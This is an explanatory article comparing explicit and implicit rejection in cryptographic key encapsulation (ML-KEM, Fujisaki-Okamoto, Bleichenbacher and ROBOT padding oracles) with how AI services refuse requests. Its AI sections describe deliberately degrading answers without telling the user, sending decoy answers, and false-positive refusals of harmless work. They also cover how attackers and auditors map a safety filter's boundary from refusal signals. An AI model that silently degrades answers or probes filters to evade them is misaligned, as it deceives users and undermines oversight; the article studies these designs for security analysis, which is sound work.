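# Explicit and implicit rejection in cryptography and in AI refusals

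## Two ways of refusing, and what a decision oracle is

A system can reject an invalid or forbidden input in two ways. Explicit rejection returns a visible failure signal. Implicit rejection returns output that looks like a normal result, so the sender cannot tell from the reply that the input was rejected. The terms come from cryptography, where they describe how a computer handles a malformed message while agreeing on a secret key with another computer. AI services face a similar choice when a user asks for something their policies forbid. They usually refuse openly, and each open refusal gives the user a little information about where the policies' limits are.

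If a user asks a chatbot for a working program that attacks a known flaw in web-server software, the service could refuse and give its reason. A sample reply in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, includes the category "cyber" and the sentence "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Or the service could send a uniform refusal, which has the same wording, code and timing whatever the reason. The user would then read something like "This request cannot be completed", the same message they would get after asking about nerve agents.

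The service could also hide the refusal. It might send a decoy answer, which is a harmless reply made to look like the harmful one requested. Here, that would be a program that resembles an attack but does nothing. Or it might use silent degradation, which is giving a deliberately weaker answer without saying so.

### The login page as an oracle

A decision oracle is a system that reveals, for each input it is given, whether it accepted or rejected that input. Someone can use it without knowing how it works, as long as they can query it repeatedly.

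Badly written login pages are an everyday example. MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives example code that prints "unknown username" when the name does not exist and "incorrect password" when only the password is wrong. An attacker can try names until the second message appears, and then has a valid username, which is half of what a login requires. In *Security problem*, a WordPress bug report, the user d0rkpress described the same behaviour and called it a "Login Oracle". The remedy in the MITRE entry is to show the same message, "incorrect username or password", for both failures.

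Two refusals with the same wording can still be told apart. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security foundation, describes a login routine that stops immediately if the username does not exist and otherwise processes the password. Both paths end in the same error message, but the second takes longer, so someone who times the response can work out whether the username exists. The status code sent with a web page can also differ even when the visible page does not. The definition of a uniform refusal therefore has to cover status code and timing as well as wording.

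Even a perfectly uniform login error, which removes the oracle for whether a username exists, leaves a second oracle for whether a username and password are correct together. The second one has to remain because a correct pair must let its owner in. OWASP recommends limiting guesses against it, for example by locking an account for a while after several failures.

Password recovery works differently. OWASP recommends replying that an email will be sent if the address is in the database, and showing the same reply whether or not it is. Someone who types in a stranger's address can't tell from this reply whether the request succeeded. The site can hide the outcome this way without failing the account's owner, who gets the real result by email.

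OWASP concedes that generic messages may confuse honest users and drive some of them away. MITRE asks developers to strike a balance between messages that are too cryptic and messages that are too detailed.

### Public keys, ciphertexts and rejected ciphertexts

The cryptographic half of the comparison concerns the key encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a public-key method by which two parties agree on a shared secret key. *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages, using Alice and Bob as the parties. Alice first generates two linked keys, publishes one as the public key, and keeps the other private. Bob then feeds the public key into an algorithm that produces a new secret key and a ciphertext, a string of bits that he can send over an open network. Finally, Alice performs decapsulation, combining the ciphertext with her private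 key to compute her own copy of Bob's secret key. They can then encrypt their traffic with the shared key. NIST, the US standards agency, specified a KEM called ML-KEM in its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024).

Since Alice's public key is public, anyone can make up a ciphertext and send it to her, including a string that no honest sender would produce. Alagic and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to get an honest user to decapsulate ciphertexts the attacker has chosen. The standard test of a KEM's security therefore lets the attacker freely use Alice's decapsulation step on any ciphertext except the one under attack. The attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker can study each reply before choosing the next ciphertext.

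Alice's software recognises such ciphertexts with a re-encryption check, in which it encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. For ciphertexts that fail the check, Hövelmanns and Kudinov, in *Treating dishonest ciphertexts in post-quantum KEMs*, distinguish explicit rejection, where the KEM returns a failure symbol, written ⊥, from implicit rejection, where it returns a pseudorandom key. A fixed procedure generates the pseudorandom key, but the key looks random to anyone who cannot see the procedure at work. A real shared key also looks random, so the substitute looks like a real one.

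Hövelmanns and Kudinov also give the decision oracle a formal shape, under the name Cvo. For a ciphertext c and a private key sk,

Cvo(c) = 1 if Dec(sk, c) is in M, and 0 otherwise,

where Dec is decryption and M is the set of possible messages. The attacker submits a string and gets back a single bit, valid or invalid. A KEM that returns ⊥ hands out that bit with every reply. A KEM that returns a pseudorandom key is meant to withhold it.

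### Where an AI refusal comes from

An AI service has no single point at which it says no. A model refusal is one that the AI model itself writes, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a policy, and a classifier block is a refusal that such a classifier causes. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that the two look different to a developer's software. A model refusal arrives as ordinary text, in the same format as any answer. A classifier block carries a machine-readable marker in a field that records why the output stopped. (Anthropic's service also returns plain error codes when an input fails its validation or copyright checks.)

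*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built at Anthropic in which the classifier first examines the user's prompt alone. As the model produces its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of text against the whole conversation. It can therefore block an answer before the first word or halfway through a sentence. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks an answer on Google's platform empties the field that would have held the text and gives the model no feedback.

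Not every flag becomes a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that takes little compute to decide which exchanges to send to a second one that takes more. In one version, about a tenth of all traffic went to the second classifier, and those users saw a refusal only if it also flagged the exchange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, including trained model refusals, system-level classifiers and "offline detection", which works outside the live exchange. The decision oracle that an outsider can consult consists only of what leaks into the reply, whether as text, code or delay, so a service may reach many internal verdicts that the outsider never sees.

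A classifier also tends to know more than it needs for a yes or no. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly available safety classifier whose output for an input x has four parts:

Output(x) = (ŷ, ĉ, s, C).

Here ŷ is the verdict, safe or unsafe, ĉ the main policy category, s the classifier's confidence in that category, and C any further categories that apply. The designers include the extra detail so that an operator can, for example, block a clear case of cyber-abuse automatically but send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a human reviewer. The operator doesn't have to show any of it to the user. Passing on all four parts would give an attacker much more information than a decision oracle does, since the confidence score can rise or fall between two requests that are both refused. Real services reveal something between nothing and all of this detail. Google Cloud reports one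 code for prohibited content and another, "OTHER", for the remaining reasons to block a prompt. The second code gives almost no reason for the refusal, but it does show that the prompt wasn't blocked under the prohibited content code.

### Who probes a filter, and what a map of it is

We can think of a filter as a rule that either accepts or refuses each possible request. Its boundary lies between similar requests that it treats differently. Mapping the boundary means sending many requests and recording the outcomes until one can predict how the filter will treat a new request.

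Attackers have an obvious motive to probe these systems, and companies also pay people to attack their own, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against the final version of its classifiers, which found one high-risk vulnerability. For an older system, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A determined group can therefore collect several hundred thousand replies, along with whatever each one discloses.

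In these trials, a reply that got past the filter counted as harmful only if it satisfied at least half as many points of a grading rubric as an unguarded model's answer. A vulnerability counted as high-risk only if it produced such replies to more than five of eight target questions. The scoring thus separates getting past the filter from getting a useful answer. A disguised refusal would try to exploit that difference by giving a decoy answer that looks like acceptance, so that the attacker still has to find out whether the content is useful.

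Researchers also map refusal boundaries, to audit models. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) defines "refusal discovery" as the task of finding every topic that a model will not discuss. The researchers first tested their approach on an open model, where they could check the result against public safety training data, and recovered 31 of 36 topics with 1,000 prompts. They also applied it to DeepSeek-R1-70B and found patterns consistent with training for political censorship. This kind of audit depends on recognisable refusals, so a service that disguised its refusals would hide the boundary from auditors as well as attackers.

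Ordinary users run into the boundary by accident when a filter flags a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on harmless queries during a month of traffic to one of its models. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

The boundary may also differ between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that its "refusal boundary" can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. A boundary mapped from one account may then be wrong for another, and heavy probing could itself get the account flagged.

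### Why a uniform refusal is still explicit

Someone who receives a uniform refusal doesn't learn the reason but still knows that the service refused. That accept-or-reject bit is all that a decision oracle supplies, so a uniform refusal is not the AI counterpart of implicit rejection, even though both reveal less than a refusal with a reason.

A KEM with explicit rejection is already uniform in this sense. In Hövelmanns and Kudinov's algorithm, decapsulation can fail because decryption yields no message or because the message does not re-encrypt to the received ciphertext. The explicit version returns ⊥ in both cases. Cryptographers who also wanted to hide whether decapsulation had failed had to replace ⊥ with output that looks like a success. Among AI refusals, only a disguised reply similarly hides that a refusal took place.

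| Design | What the sender receives | Does the sender know of the refusal? | Does the sender know the reason? | Counterpart in a KEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a named reason | A refusal plus a category or explanation | Yes | Yes, at least roughly | Explicit rejection with an error code added |
| Uniform refusal | The same wording, code and timing every time | Yes | No | Explicit rejection (⊥) |
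| Disguised reply | A decoy answer or a silently degraded one | Not while the disguise holds | No | Implicit rejection (a pseudorandom key) |

A design's place in this table depends on what the sender can detect, not on what the operator intended. A decoy that users learn to recognise is therefore an explicit rejection in an unusual format. The same criterion applies to fallback, the practice of passing a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic makes its fallbacks visible by naming the model that wrote the reply and marking the point of the handoff, so the user gets an answer and also learns that a classifier declined the original request. Without those labels, the same handoff would be silent degradation. Anthropic has also tried the silent approach, with a hidden safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 that it later withdrew.

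This raises two separate questions. The first is how much it helps to make refusals uniform and hide their reasons if an attacker still learns of every refusal. The second is whether a refusal can be disguised as a real answer when the output is text. A pseudorandom key passes for a real one because neither has any content to inspect, but a person who asked for a working program can read it and run it.

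## How a key encapsulation mechanism rejects a bad ciphertext

To disguise a rejection, a KEM must first be able to tell good ciphertexts from bad ones reliably. Most newer designs do both with the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform, which Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto published in 1999 and other cryptographers later adapted to KEMs. The transform turns a public-key encryption scheme that is safe only against eavesdroppers into a KEM meant to withstand attackers who also send their own ciphertexts. According to Hövelmanns and Kudinov, every KEM that reached the later rounds of NIST's selection process for quantum-resistant cryptography used some version of it.

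### The Fujisaki-Okamoto transform

Ordinary public-key encryption takes a public key pk, a message m and a random string r. Because r is random, one message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts. The transform computes r from the message instead, so each message has only one ciphertext for a given public key. It uses two hash functions, G and H, which turn any input into a random-looking string and always give the same output for the same input.

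In the version that Hövelmanns and Kudinov analyse, Bob encapsulates in three steps:

1. He picks a random message m.
2. He computes the ciphertext c = Enc(pk, m; G(m)), using G(m) where the random string would normally go.
3. He computes the shared key K = H(m), keeps it, and sends c to Alice.

The message m is a random string, too long for anyone to guess, that exists only so that both sides can hash it. Each m has exactly one proper ciphertext, which anyone who knows m can recompute.

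Alice uses this fact when she decapsulates:

1. She decrypts c with her private key and gets a message m′.
2. She encrypts m′ again, computing c′ = Enc(pk, m′; G(m′)).
3. If c′ equals c, she returns the key H(m′).
4. If they differ, or if decryption gave no message at all, she rejects. The explicit variant returns ⊥. The implicit variant returns H(c, seed), where the seed is a random string that her software created along with her key pair and stores next to the private key.

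Many encryption schemes tolerate small disturbances, so an attacker who intercepted Bob's ciphertext could change it slightly without changing the message inside. Cryptographers call this weakness malleability. If Alice skipped the re-encryption check, she would accept the changed ciphertext and compute H(m), which is Bob's key, and an attacker who saw her result would then have that key. In *(Un)breakable Curses*, Hövelmanns, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) identify malleability as the problem that re-encryption solves. They also note that re-encryption takes a lot of computation and has enabled attacks that exploit physical traces such as power use.

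### An honest ciphertext and an altered one

When Bob's ciphertext arrives intact, Alice decrypts it and gets m′ = m. This means G(m′) is the same string Bob used, so the second encryption reproduces c and Alice returns H(m). Both variants do the same thing here, because they differ only in what Alice does after a failed comparison.

If an attacker flips a few bits of c in transit, the recipient gets a different ciphertext, c₁. Decrypting c₁ may still give m, but re-encrypting m yields c, not c₁. Decryption may instead give another message m′, whose one proper ciphertext is almost certainly not c₁ either, or it may give nothing. The check fails in all of these cases.

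| What Alice receives | Re-encryption check | Explicit variant returns | Implicit variant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's ciphertext c | Match | H(m) | H(m) |
| Altered ciphertext c₁ | Mismatch | ⊥ | H(c₁, seed) |
| c₁ a second time | Mismatch | ⊥ | H(c₁, seed), the same key as before |

With explicit rejection, Alice's application immediately receives an error and can close the connection. With implicit rejection, it receives a key of the right length and carries on. The failure becomes apparent only when the two sides try to use their keys, because Bob holds H(m) while Alice holds H(c₁, seed), which only she can compute. In the discussion that followed *Updates for FIPS 203* (Moody, 2024), Simon Hoerder objected that the draft ML-KEM standard called the output a "shared secret key" even in this case, when the two sides don't share it.

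### The version in ML-KEM

ML-KEM builds on an encryption scheme called K-PKE, which hides a message in a system of linear equations with small errors added. To send one bit, Bob produces an equation that is either nearly right or far off. Alice knows the secret variables, so she can work out the correct value and tell which he sent. NIST forbids using K-PKE by itself because it does not resist attackers who submit their own ciphertexts.

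The standard's decapsulation procedure wraps K-PKE in the transform. Here ek is Alice's public key, h is a hash of ek, z is the secret seed of 32 bytes, J is another hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings:

m′ = K-PKE.Decrypt(private key, c)

(K′, r′) = G(m′ ‖ h)

K̄ = J(z ‖ c)

c′ = K-PKE.Encrypt(ek, m′, r′)

If c ≠ c′, replace K′ with K̄. Return K′.

One call to G produces both the shared key and the randomness for encryption, and the hash h ties both to Alice's public key. The procedure always computes the rejection key K̄, even when the ciphertext is valid and K̄ goes unused. The result of the comparison must also stay secret, so NIST requires the software to destroy it before finishing and forbids returning it in any form. The procedure returns a 32-byte string whether it accepts or rejects the ciphertext.

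The errors in the equations mean that an honest ciphertext can, very rarely, decrypt to the wrong message. The check then fails, and Alice ends up with K̄ while Bob has K. NIST gives the probability of such a decapsulation failure for each of ML-KEM's three sizes:

| Version | Ciphertext length | Decapsulation failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 768 bytes | 2^−138.8 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,088 bytes | 2^−164.8 |
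| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 2^−174.8 |

The highest of these rates is about one failure in 6 × 10^41 exchanges. PQShield (2026) evaluated the standard and judged the rates operationally safe, but NIST estimated them by assuming that the hash functions behave like perfectly random ones. Hövelmanns (2024), in *Explicitly rejecting Fujisaki-Okamoto and worst-case correctness*, calls the available bounds heuristic. She also reports a mismatch that Manuel Barbosa noticed while formally verifying Kyber, the design from which NIST derived ML-KEM. The security proofs require the probability that an attacker who holds the private key can find a message that fails, but the scripts that produce the estimates model someone without the private key.

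Implicit rejection does not cover every bad input. A ciphertext for ML-KEM-768 must be exactly 1,088 bytes long, and NIST requires software to check the length of every ciphertext before decapsulating it. If the length is wrong, decapsulation must not run, so no substitute key comes out and the failure is visible. The failure reveals nothing new to the sender, who could have counted the bytes.

### Why the seed is secret and never changes

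If an attacker knew the seed, they could compute H(c₁, seed) for any ciphertext they sent and compare it with the key Alice was using. A match would mean that Alice had rejected the ciphertext, so implicit rejection would leak as much as explicit rejection.

The seed also has to stay the same. An accepted ciphertext gives the same key every time Alice decapsulates it, because H(m) does not change. If her software drew fresh randomness for each rejection, an attacker could send the same ciphertext twice and learn from two different keys that Alice had rejected it. Hashing the ciphertext together with the seed prevents every rejected ciphertext from producing the same key, which an attacker could recognise.

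A team at the chipmaker NXP nevertheless proposed randomising the seed, z, in a post to NIST's public mailing list titled *Implicit Rejection in Kyber* (Schneider, 2022). Protecting a long-lived secret such as z against physical measurement adds substantial overhead on a chip, and the team hoped to reduce it by mixing an optional random value into z. The cryptographer Mike Hamburg replied that anyone able to observe some function of the output could then tell whether Alice had rejected the ciphertext, so Kyber would lose the advantage that implicit rejection gave it in formal proofs. Daniel J. Bernstein, another cryptographer, called the mechanism "fragile" and pointed to his own attack on a different KEM, NTRU-HRSS, which exploits a natural memory fault. A fault that alters the stored seed changes the keys for rejected ciphertexts but not for accepted ones, which could let an attacker tell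 the two apart.

In Moody's post, NIST asked whether to compute J(c ‖ z) instead of J(z ‖ c), because NXP had said this would make physical protection easier. Bas Westerbaan advised against making the change without analysing it. With c first, two ciphertexts that put the hash function in the same internal state would produce the same rejection key whatever z was. Finding such a pair should be infeasible for a good hash function, but with z first the attacker cannot compute the internal state. The final standard keeps z first.

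### Chosen-ciphertext security

The formal goal of all these designs is chosen-ciphertext security, often written IND-CCA, which is defined as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The challenger runs encapsulation, which produces a ciphertext c* and its real key, and also draws an unrelated random key.
3. The challenger tosses a coin. The attacker receives c* together with either the real key or the random one, depending on the coin.
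4. The attacker may adaptively submit any ciphertexts except c* and receives whatever decapsulation returns.
5. The attacker says which key they were given.

Guessing blindly succeeds half the time. The attacker's advantage is the distance between their success probability and one half:

Adv(A) = | Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1/2 |.

A KEM has chosen-ciphertext security if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible advantage in the game. Without step 4, the game measures only passive security, which the underlying encryption scheme already has.

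The importance of step 4 is easy to underestimate. KEMTLS, a protocol for secure web connections, has one part that uses each key pair only once. Thom Wiggers recalled in Schneider's thread that he and his co-authors had assumed passive security would be enough for that part. An expert found that their proof needed the KEM to remain secure against at least one decapsulation query.

### Where the proofs need the verdict

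Cryptographers usually prove a KEM secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also break the underlying encryption scheme. *A Modular Analysis of the Fujisaki-Okamoto Transformation* (Hofheinz, Hövelmanns and Kiltz, 2017) does this for both kinds of rejection. It splits the transform into two parts. The first replaces the random string with G(m) and adds the re-encryption check. The second hashes the message into a key and specifies what to return on failure.

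For the hashing part, the starting point is one-wayness. A scheme is one-way if an attacker who sees the public key and a ciphertext cannot find the message inside. Hofheinz and colleagues give this attacker some help in the form of oracles. A plaintext-checking oracle takes a message and a ciphertext and says whether the ciphertext decrypts to that message:

Pco(m, c) = 1 if Dec(sk, c) = m, and 0 otherwise.

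The validity oracle is Cvo, the decision oracle for ciphertexts.

Suppose an attacker B can break the KEM. The proof constructs a second attacker, A, that runs B and uses its success to find the hidden message. A must answer B's decapsulation queries without the private key, so it answers each one with a new random key and keeps a list. In this version, the shared key is a hash of both the message m and the ciphertext c. If B later requests the hash of some m and c, A uses Pco to check whether c decrypts to m. If it does, A returns the key already on the list, so B never sees an inconsistency.

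With explicit rejection A has a further problem, because some queries ought to get ⊥ and A can't tell which. The validity oracle supplies that information. With implicit rejection A doesn't need it, since an invalid ciphertext should get a random-looking key anyway. The two results are:

Explicit: Adv(B) ≤ Adv(A), where A has both Pco and Cvo.

Implicit: Adv(B) ≤ Adv(A) + q_H / |M|, where A has only Pco.

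Here q_H is the number of hashes B computes and |M| is the number of possible messages. The extra fraction accounts for the chance that B guesses the secret seed, which in this construction is as long as a message.

At this stage implicit rejection looks clearly better because it needs a weaker assumption about the encryption scheme, which has to stay one-way only against an attacker without a validity oracle.

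The other half of the transform removes most of that benefit. Hofheinz and colleagues show that after adding the re-encryption check, A can answer validity queries without any oracle. The proof treats hash functions as random functions that everyone has to query to use, so A can see every message that B has fed into G. When B asks whether a ciphertext c is valid, A encrypts each of these messages in the prescribed way and answers yes if one of them gives c, and no otherwise.

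This method can fail if B produces a valid ciphertext without first computing G of its message, which B could do only by luck. A scheme is γ-spread if no ciphertext of any message comes up with probability above 2^−γ, which limits the chance that any one guess is correct. For such a scheme, the total error over q_V validity queries is at most q_V · 2^−γ.

Correctness failures also add an error, but to the bounds for both variants. When Hofheinz and colleagues combine the two halves, starting from a passively secure encryption scheme, the bound for explicit rejection exceeds the one for implicit rejection by q · 2^−γ, where q is the number of hash queries the attacker makes. Designers can make that term negligible by using encryption with enough randomness.

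### Comparing the two variants directly

After Christian Majenz and two colleagues reported that their best bounds for the two variants were nearly equal, Bernstein objected in Schneider's thread that similar bounds do not prove similar security. If we can prove only that each KEM loses at most 200 units of security compared with the encryption scheme, he argued, one might lose nothing and the other might lose all 200. A fair comparison has to relate the two KEMs directly to each other.

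Implicit rejection was already known to be at least as secure as explicit rejection. An attacker who receives ⊥ from an explicit KEM can replace it with a pseudorandom key made from a seed of their own. This turns the explicit KEM's replies into those of an implicit one, so any attack on the implicit version also works on the explicit version.

In January 2025, Hövelmanns and Kudinov studied the opposite direction, asking whether an attacker against the explicit version could also break the implicit version, where every query returns something that looks like a key. To do this, they had to determine when the explicit version would have returned ⊥, using replies designed to hide that information.

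They do it with the attacker's own record of hash queries. Given a ciphertext c, they look for a message in the record that encrypts to c. If there is none, they answer ⊥. If they find a message m, they submit c to the implicit KEM and compare the key that comes back with H(m). Equal keys mean acceptance, and different keys mean ⊥. For attackers without quantum computers, the result is

Adv(explicit) ≤ Adv(implicit) + ε + q_D · 2^−γ + q_D · q_H · 2^−n,

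where q_D is the number of decapsulation queries and n is the length of the key in bits. The third term is the chance of guessing a valid ciphertext without hashing its message. With γ = 200, for example, an attacker making 2^64 queries would get at most 2^−136 from it. The last term is the chance that a rejection key happens to coincide with a real one.

The remaining term, ε, covers the edge case in which an attacker finds a message m whose ciphertext decrypts to a different message m′ that encrypts to the same ciphertext. The ciphertext then passes the check although it decrypts wrongly. This can't happen in a scheme that always decrypts correctly, and Hövelmanns and Kudinov expect it to be very rare in others. They doubt that it matters in practice, since both variants accept such a ciphertext and return the same key, but they did not find a way to remove the term from the proof.

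Some KEMs start from randomised encryption with enough randomness and derive that randomness by hashing the message, as Kyber does. For these KEMs, explicit rejection is no less secure than implicit rejection, apart from the edge case and some very small terms. The result extends to quantum attackers, with larger error terms, in a model where the proof can use a special tool to extract the attacker's hash queries. Hövelmanns and Kudinov also prove a much weaker guarantee without this tool.

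### A sender can predict the verdict

The proofs work because the attacker already has all the information used to reconstruct the verdict. An attacker knows which messages they have hashed and which ciphertexts they have computed from them. Alice will accept c if they built it by the proper procedure, and reject it if they altered someone else's ciphertext or made one up, unless the result happens to be valid. Since they can predict her verdict before sending c, they learn almost nothing new from her reply.

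The re-encryption check is what makes this possible. Without it, the fate of a slightly altered ciphertext could depend on Alice's private key or on the unknown message inside, and each verdict would be a measurement of something secret. The check replaces that uncertain outcome with a rule the sender can apply alone: a ciphertext is valid if it is the one proper encryption of its message. A decision oracle is dangerous only to the extent that its answers are hard to predict, and here the transform has made them easy to predict. (The contrast with an AI filter, whose boundary an outsider does not know in advance, comes up later.)

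Decryption failures are an exception. A sender who follows every step correctly expects acceptance, and whether a particular ciphertext fails can depend on the private key. A failure therefore carries information, and researchers have shown that attackers can exploit failures to learn about the key. Implicit rejection does not hide the failure in the chosen-ciphertext game, since an attacker who knows m can compute H(m) and see that Alice's key is different. Schemes protect against this by making failures too rare to find, which is why Hofheinz and colleagues include a failure term for both variants.

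The argument does not apply to KEMs such as Classic McEliece and some versions of NTRU, whose underlying encryption uses no random string that G(m) could replace. Hamburg explained in Schneider's thread that their ciphertexts remain somewhat malleable. An attacker may be able to turn an encryption of an unknown message into an encryption of a related one, and whether the result is valid can depend on the original message. He wrote that these KEMs do need either implicit rejection or an extra hash of the message, sent with the ciphertext, which the receiver checks.

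Bernstein accepted that deriving randomness from a hash blocks the easy ways of altering a ciphertext, but he knew of no studies of how well it withstands an attacker prepared to try, say, 2^64 modifications. In 2022 he advised using implicit rejection and treating other defences as additions to it. Hövelmanns and Kudinov's later theorem partly addresses his doubts for Kyber-like designs, because it compares explicit and implicit rejection directly, but it doesn't establish how secure either is.

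### Why designers still chose implicit rejection

Edoardo Persichetti introduced implicit rejection into the Fujisaki-Okamoto setting in 2012, according to Hofheinz and colleagues. When NIST's selection process began a few years later, the main argument for implicit rejection was that it made security against quantum attackers easier to prove. A quantum attacker can query a hash function on many inputs at once, and in the standard model of such attacks a proof cannot simply use a list of those queries, which had been the easiest way to reconstruct a missing ⊥. Implicit rejection avoided this problem because it never returns ⊥.

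Hövelmanns and Majenz write in *A note on Failing gracefully* that earlier quantum proofs needed implicit rejection to avoid "extreme additional reduction losses". If the loss in a proof is large, designers who want to rely on the proof must use bigger keys and ciphertexts to compensate. For years, proofs for explicit rejection either required an additional hash in the ciphertext or gave much weaker guarantees. Comparable bounds arrived only in 2022, the year Schneider questioned Kyber's seed, and by then Kyber already used implicit rejection.

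Hamburg thought the apparent security advantage for Kyber was probably "an artifact of the proof". He still liked implicit rejection for engineering reasons. A decapsulation function that always returns a key is simpler to use and test, and it gives programmers who call it fewer chances to mishandle an error. Once the function works that way, he added, "you might as well enjoy the proof and testability advantages".

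Hoerder disagreed about the programmers. In the same thread, he described a protocol that decapsulates a bad ciphertext, receives a substitute key and runs into an error only when it tries to use that key. The attacker can see how the protocol handles the error, and so still learns of the rejection. The system has also done unnecessary work, which an attacker could exploit to overload it, and lost time it might have needed for a safety response. Hoerder would have preferred an error signal alongside the key, provided that it caused no security problem within Kyber.

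Bernstein replied that a late error can be harmless if the protocol authenticates its messages well enough, because the authentication acts as another check on the key. But he expected people to use NIST's KEM in many protocols, including some that depend on full chosen-ciphertext security. He advised against certifying a separate class of implementations without working implicit rejection unless the savings would greatly affect adoption.

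Implicit rejection requires some extra hashing and another secret to guard, and for ML-KEM, later proofs suggest that it adds little security beyond the re-encryption check. NIST kept it in the final standard, where it works as a precaution against mistakes in the proofs or in protocols built around the KEM. Hövelmanns and Kudinov advise designers not to rely on implicit rejection alone, since a timing difference or an aborted connection can turn it into explicit rejection. They suggest that cautious designers choose a KEM whose explicit version also has a security proof.

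## How hidden rejections have become visible in practice

Designers have tried to hide rejections in RSA for longer than in any other system. RSA is a public-key system that came into wide use with the Netscape browser in 1994. The most common form of RSA encryption has no re-encryption check, so the receiver checks only the padding, the filler bytes that surround a message. A sender who tampers with someone else's ciphertext can't predict whether the result will pass, so each acceptance or rejection reveals something about the hidden message.

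### One bit from an error message

Under the padding standard PKCS #1 v1.5, a valid block starts with the bytes 00 and 02. At least eight random non-zero bytes follow, then a zero byte, then the message. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed that an attacker who learns only whether the padding is valid can decrypt a ciphertext without the private key.

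The attack works because RSA is malleable. Anyone with the public key can multiply a hidden block m by a number s without knowing m. If the receiver accepts the result, its first two bytes must be 00 and 02, so

2B ≤ ms mod n < 3B,

where n is a number in the public key, k is its length in bytes and B = 2^(8(k−2)). Each acceptance rules out many possible values of m. Bleichenbacher estimated that about 2^20 queries, roughly a million, would leave only one value for a 1,024-bit key. Later methods may need as few as 3,800, according to Hubert Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*.

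Bleichenbacher's attack needed only an error message that web servers already sent. Cryptographers had often dismissed attacks of this kind as theoretical because they assumed the attacker would need a device that returned whole decrypted messages. In SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections, a server sent an alert and closed the connection if the padding was bad, and continued if it was good. The attacker could not complete the connection without knowing the secret inside the ciphertext, but the server's response had already revealed whether the padding was good.

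Bleichenbacher also warned about two less obvious leaks in servers that check a digital signature after checking the padding. If the server reports the two failures differently, the attacker learns which check failed. If it sends the same error for both, the reply still takes longer when the padding is valid, because the server checks the signature only in that case.

### Different silences

The designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old padding and tried to hide whether it was valid. *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, by Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), describes the countermeasure. The server generates a random secret before it decrypts anything, and if the padding is bad, it continues with the random secret. The client must then send a message that depends on the shared secret. An attacker who doesn't know the secret fails at this point whether the padding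 was good or bad, and should receive the same alert in both cases. This is implicit rejection, although it predates the use of that idea in modern KEMs.

Böck and colleagues tested how well servers had implemented it. They sent each server five differently formatted messages and looked for any difference in how it responded, including the number of alerts and the state of the network connection. Responses differed at 27 of the 100 most popular domains. In the two scans that best captured the situation before vendors issued fixes, they found 27,965 vulnerable hosts among the top million, or 2.8%. They describe these figures as rough estimates.

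Researchers traced the ROBOT flaw to nine vendors and open-source projects: F5, Citrix, Radware, Palo Alto Networks, IBM, Cisco, Bouncy Castle, Erlang and WolfSSL. Their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, later added products from Symantec, Unisys, Cavium and others. F5 equipment accounted for about 21,000 of the vulnerable hosts and was common at prominent sites. OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, had implemented the countermeasure correctly, which probably limited how many hosts were vulnerable.

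The replies that separated good padding from bad often contained no description of an error:

| Product | Reply to valid padding | Reply to invalid padding |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ACE | Alert 20 | Alert 47 |
| F5 BIG-IP, one variant | One alert | The same alert twice |
| Radware Alteon | Alert 51 | Connection reset |
| Citrix NetScaler, with some ciphers | Connection reset | Silence until a timeout |
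| Cisco ASA | Silence until a timeout | Connection reset |

In the last two rows, a timeout meant bad padding on the Citrix device and good padding on the Cisco one. An attacker doesn't need to know in advance what a signal means, because they can send a valid message of their own and see what happens.

Such differences were hard to remove completely, and Facebook's first fix missed one. Böck and colleagues had used the original flaw, which came from Facebook's own changes to OpenSSL, to sign a message with the private key of Facebook's web certificate. The company patched its servers within a week. The researchers then tried leaving out the last two messages that a client normally sends. The patched server waited for them if the padding was good, but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook fixed this too within a week of hearing about it.

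Some owners could not repair their systems. Cisco had stopped selling its ACE devices in 2013 and issued no fix, and the devices supported only RSA encryption for agreeing on a key. An attacker could record traffic to servers with this limitation and decrypt it later.

### Nanoseconds and a debugging line

Kario, who works at the software company Red Hat, found that timing versions of the attack were easier to exploit than the ROBOT researchers had suggested. Their website described these versions as very hard to exploit in practice, but they had not tested response times. Kario tested OpenSSL, NSS (the library in Firefox), GnuTLS, and two Python libraries, M2Crypto and pyca/cryptography. All five revealed information about the decrypted message through timing.

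The Python libraries pyca/cryptography and M2Crypto call OpenSSL to decrypt and turn its error into a Python exception, which takes extra time. In pyca/cryptography the difference was about 7.5 microseconds in a call lasting about 105 microseconds, and Kario needed 100 measurements to tell good padding from bad. He decrypted a ciphertext in just under four hours on an ordinary desktop. In M2Crypto the difference was 0.6 microseconds, and the same attack took about nine hours.

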